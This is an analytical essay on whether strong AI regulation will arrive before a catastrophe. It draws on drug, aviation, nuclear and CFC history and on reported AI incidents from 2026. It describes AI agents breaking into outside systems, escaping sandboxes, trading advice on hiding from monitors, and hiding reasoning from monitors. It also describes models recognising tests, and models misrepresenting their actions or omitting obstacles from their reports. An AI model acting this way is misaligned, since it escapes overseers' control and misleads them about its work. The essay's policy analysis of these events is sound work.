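An authority warned about a product can stop it only if the law allows, and legislators have often granted that power only after people died. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. Nobody at the company had tested the mixture for safety, and no law required them to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol, whereas selling it as a "solution" would have been legal.

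If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that regulation ends races to the bottom on safety, forecasters need to know when strong AI rules will arrive.

### Three disasters and their laws

Congress had been considering a stronger drug bill since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths, it enacted the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

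That law limited the harm the next disaster did in the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, damaged the limbs and organs of about 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, restarting the 60-day review period each time, until the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961. The American company had legally given doctors samples to try on patients, and at least 17 American children were injured. In October 1962 Congress replaced the automatic permission with a requirement for FDA approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

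The 1962 requirement that drugmakers prove their drugs' effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959 and whose bill had stalled. In both 1938 and 1962, Congress responded to a disaster largely by passing what legislators had already drafted.

Aviation reform took a little longer. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in airspace where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart, and all 128 people on board died. In April and May 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. That August, Congress put civil and military air traffic under a new Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA.

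| Disaster | Harm | Law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn November 1961 | About 10,000 injured babies worldwide | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 128 deaths | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months |

These cases are famous because a law followed, so they can't show how often a disaster produces one. They do suggest that laws follow fastest when the harm appears quickly and people soon know which product or practice caused it. Asbestos and leaded gasoline killed far more people, but regulators took decades to act on them.

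### Why a disaster changes the politics

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. A hypothetical rule might cost ten firms $100 million each per year and save 500 lives a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the rule costs $1 billion a year and provides $5 billion in benefits. But those benefits come to only about $15 per American. A firm will spend heavily on lobbying to avoid losing $100 million, whereas hardly anyone will write to Congress over $15. The 500 people can't organise either, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

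After a disaster, the victims are identifiable, and their relatives can call for regulation. A woman in Tulsa wrote to President Roosevelt about watching her small daughter die from Elixir Sulfanilamide. Careful firms may also start to support regulation, because they want customers to trust their products again. But public attention fades, so a bill may fail if legislators still have to write it.

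AI fits part of this account. The costs of regulation would fall on a few rich developers, and most people support rules without making them a priority. A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* found that 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but there was still no federal law requiring them by early December 2026. Unlike Massengill, several developers are asking for such a law.

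### Two cases in which the rules came first

The United States required licences for nuclear power before it had a nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began operating in December 1957.

This was politically easy because the government had invented the technology, kept much of it secret and owned the fuel. Licences gave companies new rights, so no existing business stood to lose. Hiroshima had also made the danger obvious. The companies needed further help from Congress because an official 1957 study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, far more than insurers would cover. That year, Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident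 at $560 million.

Early rules were not necessarily good. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 came before most of the harm it was meant to prevent, but British scientists had already reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Under the protocol, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely.

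A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell substitutes. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so DuPont had reason to prefer limits that also bound its foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive.

Frontier AI also has few leading producers, and American ones have a similar reason to want rules that bind foreign rivals. But private companies developed the technology with their own money and already have customers, so a licence would restrict what they can already do. They also have no obvious substitute to sell. A CFC maker could abandon the hazardous chemical and stay in the refrigeration business, while a developer that stops making its models more capable gives up what customers and investors are paying for.

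### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why early regulation is hard even for legislators who want it. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. With leaded gasoline, for example, the United States had fewer service stations and engines to convert in 1925 than in the 1970s, but Alice Hamilton couldn't yet produce the evidence that regulators had later.

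Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised favoring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By this standard, a hosted AI model is preferable to an open-weight one, at least until customers depend on it.

Laws can address either half of the dilemma. If developers must publish their safety work and report incidents, legislators learn about the harm sooner. If a regulator can block or withdraw a model, it can still act on what it learns. A country that adopts only the first kind of rule may find out about a danger early but have no way to stop it.

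### What the European and state laws require

The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later, on August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. According to Nolan, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or two days for the most severe. Separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Those rules have little effect on whether a developer releases a frontier model.

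The Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But the Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law gives nobody the power to stop a release, and the maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. For a developer with 50 billion dollars in yearly revenue, that penalty is 0.002 percent of revenue, while the largest European fine would be 1.5 billion dollars.

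New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires much the same but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped the ban in the final agreement with the governor.

| Rules | Publish | Report incidents | Block or withdraw a model |
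|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data, with most safety documents going to the regulator | Yes | After release, since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | Within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and model reports | Within 72 hours | No |
| US federal government | No general duty | No general duty | Export controls, used in June 2026 |

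Developers have at least published documents in response to rules that require them. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices met the Californian and European requirements, including those on incident response. The company said its existing safety framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the document is better evidence of compliance than of a change in release decisions.

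### Federal control without a federal law

President Donald Trump's administration first tried to reduce regulation. The law firm DWT (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that aimed to pre-empt or penalise state rules the administration considered burdensome. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This demonstrated ability prompted the administration to change course before any comparable disaster had occurred.

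The resulting order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a highly capable model before offering it to other trusted partners. The order states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump worried that it would stifle innovation.

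But on June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently alerted officials to a way around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The suspension took the models away from the general public, and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

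OpenAI then accepted a limit without a formal order. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received clearance for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become licensing, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, but its account of GPT-5.6 is hard to dispute, because OpenAI had a finished model it wanted to sell and waited for permission.

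This is a real difference from 1937, when the FDA had to rely on the word "elixir". But the government relies on export controls, which govern access by foreigners and are therefore an awkward tool against a model that endangers people at home through its own actions. Without published criteria, officials can also treat similar companies differently. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered.

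The testers also lack the protection an independent regulator would have. The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut a third of the staff at the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it was responsible for the success of the industry whose safety it judged.

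### Whether the laws covered the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, six months after SB 53 took effect. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
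- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below the billion dollars the law requires for a catastrophe. Only the law's part on deception could apply, and a company could argue that its agents had evaded controls without deceiving anyone, or that the event had not shown a higher catastrophic risk. The case for reporting the German wiki incident is somewhat stronger, because the agents there had swapped advice on hiding from human monitors. Tyler Johnston is therefore probably right that the American transparency laws didn't cover the break-in, though whether they covered the wiki incident is arguable.

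The European position was better but still uncertain. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the wiki, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so an incident during the testing of an unreleased model might fall outside it. When the agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July, the Commission was still some weeks from being able to enforce the duty to report.

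Older laws filled some of the gaps. California's attorney general sued OpenAI without relying on a special rule about rogue agents. Criminal law fits less well. In June, Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

On September 9, Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposed requiring a company to notify the owner promptly if one of its models got past another organisation's security and gained material access to protected systems or confidential information. This duty would cover many of these cases, including Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. It might not have covered the wiki, because anyone could edit its pages and the agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions rather than the site's. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach the day after Lehane published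 the proposal.

### How governments and companies responded

Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the cyber incident at Hugging Face. Congress moved slowly, and in mid-September Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

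Lehane asked Congress to pass binding national rules before it adjourned. He acknowledged that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and endorsed four Californian bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He wanted the federal rules to cover only the few companies at the frontier, which makes it less likely that OpenAI hoped to burden smaller competitors. But a company can still support regulation in general and resist the version that would hurt it most. Lehane promised to support bills that materially raised the standard, but did not commit OpenAI to accepting a regulator's veto over its releases.

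The Federal Trade Commission used powers it already had. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents about the companies' incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can lead to penalties for misleading customers, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

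The White House preferred agreements to regulation. On September 29 it announced an accord with leading AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Days later he created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force took its first action in response to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

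The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and gave itself 120 days from October 15, until February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December six companies accepted deadlines under the accord. They are to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. The promises remain voluntary and, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

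Trump's statements gave developers little basis for planning. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

The United States and China also began to discuss limits. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said both leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The talks were at a much earlier stage than the Montreal Protocol, which limited production and restricted trade.

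Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that AI had decided few contests but that strong legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

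### The bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
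| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of them would override stronger state laws, which is a considerable change from the summer. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined a similar override with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

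The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would cover models before internal deployment as well as before release, and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. The regulator could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so could in effect ban fully automated research. Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. At the pace of 2026, a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

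### Whether a small disaster will be enough

Optimists can point out that the 1938 drug law followed more than 100 deaths, whereas break-ins that hurt nobody led to an accord, several lawsuits and bills that would give regulators a veto. Pessimists can reply that in December the federal government still had no statute written to let it stop a dangerous model. In September, after the wiki story, the AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that many people in the field were asking whether this was "the last warning shot", since the next failure would involve a smarter system.

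*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 advocacy piece from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs too weak to be dangerous will misbehave in ways that are easy to dismiss, and that people will be used to such stories by the time an AI succeeds in doing harm. A disaster that people survive would probably involve a fairly stupid system, so developers could blame terrorists or poor safeguards and propose a more capable model as the remedy. The piece also argues that governments may not respond sensibly to a shock. Covid was a strong reason to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, whether or not such research had caused the pandemic, but most of it continued.

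The essay described the response to earlier warnings as a "collective shrug". That was fair at the time, but not by the end of 2026. The new bills also address self-improving AI, although none of the summer's accidents involved it, so legislators learned more than the narrow lesson about network security. The essay had already said that a minor disaster might lead to strong measures if officials had prepared them beforehand, much as Kefauver's stalled bill was ready when thalidomide made the news.

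A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Let *w* be the yearly rate of warnings serious enough to produce a strong law, *d* the yearly rate of decisive catastrophes, and *L* the years between a warning and working rules. If both kinds of event occur at random, the chance that a warning comes first is *w* / (*w* + *d*), and the chance that no catastrophe follows during the delay is e^(−*d* × *L*). The chance that the rules arrive in time is therefore

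*w* / (*w* + *d*) × e^(−*d* × *L*).

The rates below are invented:

| Warnings per year (*w*) | Catastrophes per year (*d*) | Delay (*L*) | Chance that rules arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2 years | 94% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 years | 56% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 months | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 years | 34% |

Waiting for a warning makes sense only to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Legislators have little control over *w*, but they can shorten *L* by drafting bills and creating emergency powers in advance. If the danger grows as models improve, a two-year delay becomes more dangerous each year, and the formula with a constant *d* underestimates the risk.

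It also assumes that the rules work. The agency that Congress created after the Grand Canyon collision made air travel much safer. But about sixty years later, it certified the 737 MAX despite having full legal power to keep the plane on the ground, and a design flaw then contributed to two fatal crashes.

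## Products withheld, paused or recalled at a cost

The record of past products suggests that a company will go ahead despite a warning when no regulator steps in. The main evidence against this inference comes from companies that stopped anyway, in four well-known corporate withdrawals and a series of decisions by AI developers since 2019. The strength of that evidence depends on what the companies gave up, because a firm that stops selling something it hardly needs has shown little about what it would do with its most important product.

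### Four corporate withdrawals

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died within a few days after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, first recalled the affected batches. On October 5 it recalled all Tylenol capsules in the United States, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. The chairman, James Burke, later said that the FBI and the FDA had advised against a national recall, the FBI because it might encourage the poisoner and the FDA because it might cause more alarm. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35 percent to below 10. The company soon brought the capsules back in sealed packages and recovered most of the lost share within a year. After another fatal poisoning in 1986, it replaced its over-the-counter capsules with solid tablets.

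In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS, the long-lasting chemical in its Scotchgard fabric protector, and related compounds. The company had found PFOS in samples from American blood banks, and in one study many offspring of exposed rats had died. 3M presented the decision as voluntary, but the Environmental Protection Agency told reporters that it would have acted if the company hadn't. 3M later reformulated Scotchgard with a related chemical that leaves the body faster. It also stopped making PFOA, which it had been supplying to DuPont, and DuPont began to make its own. The makers of these chemicals had learned of the hazard decades before the announcement and kept quiet about it.

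DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On March 15, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The Montreal Protocol already required cuts, and DuPont expected to sell its substitutes at higher prices.

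The pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in September 2014, fifty years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. San Francisco, Boston and some other cities had banned tobacco sales in pharmacies, but CVS faced no imminent nationwide ban. The chain wanted to sell more health services, and selling cigarettes made that awkward. Its main rivals kept selling them. In a 2017 study, CVS researchers reported that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS became 38 percent more likely to stop buying them.

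| Withdrawal | Warning | Sales at stake | Share of yearly revenue | Pressure from regulators | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | Seven deaths | Over $100 million, once | 1.7% | The FDA and FBI advised against a national recall | The same capsules in sealed packages |
| PFOS, 2000 | Blood samples and animal studies | $320 million a year | 2% | Strong | A related chemical |
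| CFCs, 1988 | Ozone loss | $600 million a year | 2% | A treaty already required cuts | New refrigerants |
| Tobacco at CVS, 2014 | Fifty years of medical evidence | $2 billion a year | 1.6% | Local bans only | Health services |

None of these companies gave up more than about 2 percent of its revenue. Tylenol was worth much more to Johnson & Johnson than the recall cost, but the recall was a way to save the brand. The company also had an unusually easy case to make to the public, since the poisoner was to blame and the medicine was sound.

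Companies sometimes make larger voluntary withdrawals. In September 2004 the drug company Merck stopped selling the painkiller Vioxx after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx sales had been $2.5 billion the year before, about 11 percent of Merck's total, and Merck had no equivalent to replace it. But a trial had raised the same concern in 2000, and Merck kept selling the drug for four more years.

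Revenue overstates the sacrifice if the firm would soon have lost the product anyway or can sell its customers something else. Let *R* be the product's yearly sales, *m* the share that a substitute recovers and *t* the years until the law would have forced the firm to stop. The sales that the firm gives up by choice are then about

*R* × (1 − *m*) × *t*.

If substitutes recovered half of 3M's $320 million in annual sales and the regulator would otherwise have acted within two years, 3M gave up about $320 million in sales over that period. Both assumptions are invented. A cigarette maker that stopped selling in 1954 would have given up nearly all its sales for decades, with no substitute to recover them. None of the four cases shows a company giving up anything close to that, so they don't contradict the tobacco precedent.

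### What research on recalls can add

Smaller withdrawals are common enough to study statistically. Most safety recalls in the United States happen without a formal order, but they are only partly voluntary. A firm must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it has good reason to think that a defect could create a substantial hazard, and it usually negotiates the recall with the agency. Many recall notices list no injuries, so firms often act before anyone gets hurt.

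The share of recalls that come before an injury is a poor estimate of how often firms act on warnings. Suppose 100 firms each discover a dangerous defect, and 40 recall the product at once while 60 say nothing. At 30 of the silent firms, nobody gets hurt, so they never issue a recall and don't appear in the records. The other 30 recall the product after someone is injured. The records then show 70 recalls, 57 percent of them before any injury, although only 40 percent of the firms acted on the warning.

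Researchers have also asked whether investors reward early action. They usually compare a company's share price with what the market would lead one to expect on the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

Here *α* and *β* describe how the share normally moves with the market. A share that normally follows the market exactly has an abnormal return of −2 percent if it falls 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent.

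Chen, Ganesan and Liu applied this method in 2009 to American consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007. They found that investors reacted worse to proactive recalls, roughly those that firms began before customers had reported injuries, than to passive ones. They argue that investors treat a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects large losses. Jarrell and Peltzman had found in 1985 that shareholders of car and drug makers lost far more than the direct cost of a recall. Three years later, other economists re-examined the car data and found a much smaller effect. Merck's shares fell by about 27 percent on the day it withdrew Vioxx.

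One-day share price changes don't show whether early recalls pay off over ten years, and a company that waits may face worse lawsuits. But a manager who cares about the next quarter has some reason to wait for a complaint before recalling a product. A frontier developer preparing to go public has a similar reason not to announce that its newest model failed a safety test.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

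OpenAI first withheld a model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had trained and published a model of the same size.

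OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months and lost no sales, because it had no commercial product until 2020. Some researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, so this is a rare recorded case of a developer acting on a warning that proved too pessimistic.

Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to go on general sale. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.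 Anthropic's warning was therefore credible, though the danger was perhaps less dramatic than the first headlines suggested.

The limit on Mythos lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, called the launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout, and the wait let it sell this one in a safer form. This made it more like Johnson & Johnson with its sealed packages than like a company abandoning a product.

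### The slowing of Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision with a model it called Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government voluntarily.

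OpenAI had promised roughly this kind of slowdown. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, whatever the release plans. The company's leaders have the final say on those safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The slowdown is therefore an example of a developer keeping a fairly expensive promise. But OpenAI never suggested giving Astra up, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported at the time that the company intended to release it eventually.

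OpenAI was already pausing some training because of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with access to tools and code, and is rewarded for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued.

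On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its evidence, published in *Path to Astra* (2026), included a complete attack on a hardened browser, in which opening a file was enough to let the model's code run on the computer. OpenAI also reported that, after the extra weeks of work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

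OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, but only a small group of testers kept access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The release itself supports the pessimists, because OpenAI delayed it until it had reassuring evidence, and part of that evidence soon looked doubtful. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's report on the model described it as much harder to monitor than earlier ones, able to keep incriminating information out of its visible reasoning, and remarkably aware of being tested. A model like this may score zero on a test only because it recognises the test. Jackson reports that in the British government's simulations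 described earlier, GPT-6 Astra attacked even targets it had said were real.

### The second pause and the cancelled model

The next pause came within a month. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it stopped training its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and its expectation that it would have to pause again. The immediate cause was a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

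OpenAI had strengthened the isolation in August, but it failed again, and the company paused training again. Training resumed four weeks later, after OpenAI tightened security and barred the models from the internet, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 24.

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Observers had expected an announcement at its developer conference the next day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model misrepresented which actions it had taken and used outside services without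 permission.

This is the strongest case in the AI record. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and stopped the launch, although the model had hurt nobody, no outsider had exposed its faults, and no regulator is known to have objected. The warning was about the model's own behaviour, which is closer to what Carlsmith fears than criminal misuse would be.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17 at a price to developers 20 percent lower than GPT-6 Astra's (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). It is less clear whether the new model is much safer. According to a review of OpenAI's published safety results (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It showed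 more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI.

OpenAI's highlights compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the last model on sale, so they don't show how much it improved on the cancelled one. They suggest that, in effect, the new model had to behave about as well as the previous release. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean the company is losing ground, because newer models are more capable and better at recognising tests. A standard set by the last release can also loosen over time, as NASA's did, if each new model is slightly worse in a way the tests miss.

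### Pausing training and withholding a release

Stopping training and withholding a model protect different people and require a developer to give up different things, although reports on these events often call them all pauses.

| | Pausing training | Withholding a release |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Work on future models | Sales of a finished model |
| What continues | Sales of existing models | Training, and possibly use inside the company |
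| Whom it protects | Anyone a model could harm from inside the company | Customers and the people they affect |
| Main cost | Later models arrive late | The extra revenue the model would have brought |
| Examples | OpenAI in summer and from late September, Anthropic in summer | GPT-2, Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The delay to Astra in August combined the two. By contrast, Jackson reports that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the underlying model and planned to build later versions from it. The cancellation kept the deceptive model from customers but did not by itself protect outsiders from OpenAI's own experiments. The training pause already under way gave outsiders more protection.

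Only the withheld models are direct evidence for a forecast of release decisions. The training pauses bear on whether a company will stop research that endangers others before it has anything to sell, a decision few cigarette or chemical makers ever faced. The record on this is mixed but better than the pessimistic inference would suggest. Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But each of these pauses followed an accident or a breach of containment rather than a purely theoretical argument that the next model might be dangerous.

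### What the restraint cost

No developer has published the revenue it lost, so outsiders have to estimate. Suppose that a company earns *R* a year, that a new model would raise its revenue by a fraction *x*, and that the company sells the model *t* days late. It loses about

*R* × *x* × *t* / 365.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after the cancelled model's planned launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned. If, for illustration, annual revenue *R* is $50 billion and the new model would have raised it by *x* = 5 percent, a 47-day delay costs about $320 million, or 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. If *x* is 20 percent, the loss is about $1.3 billion, or 2.6 percent.

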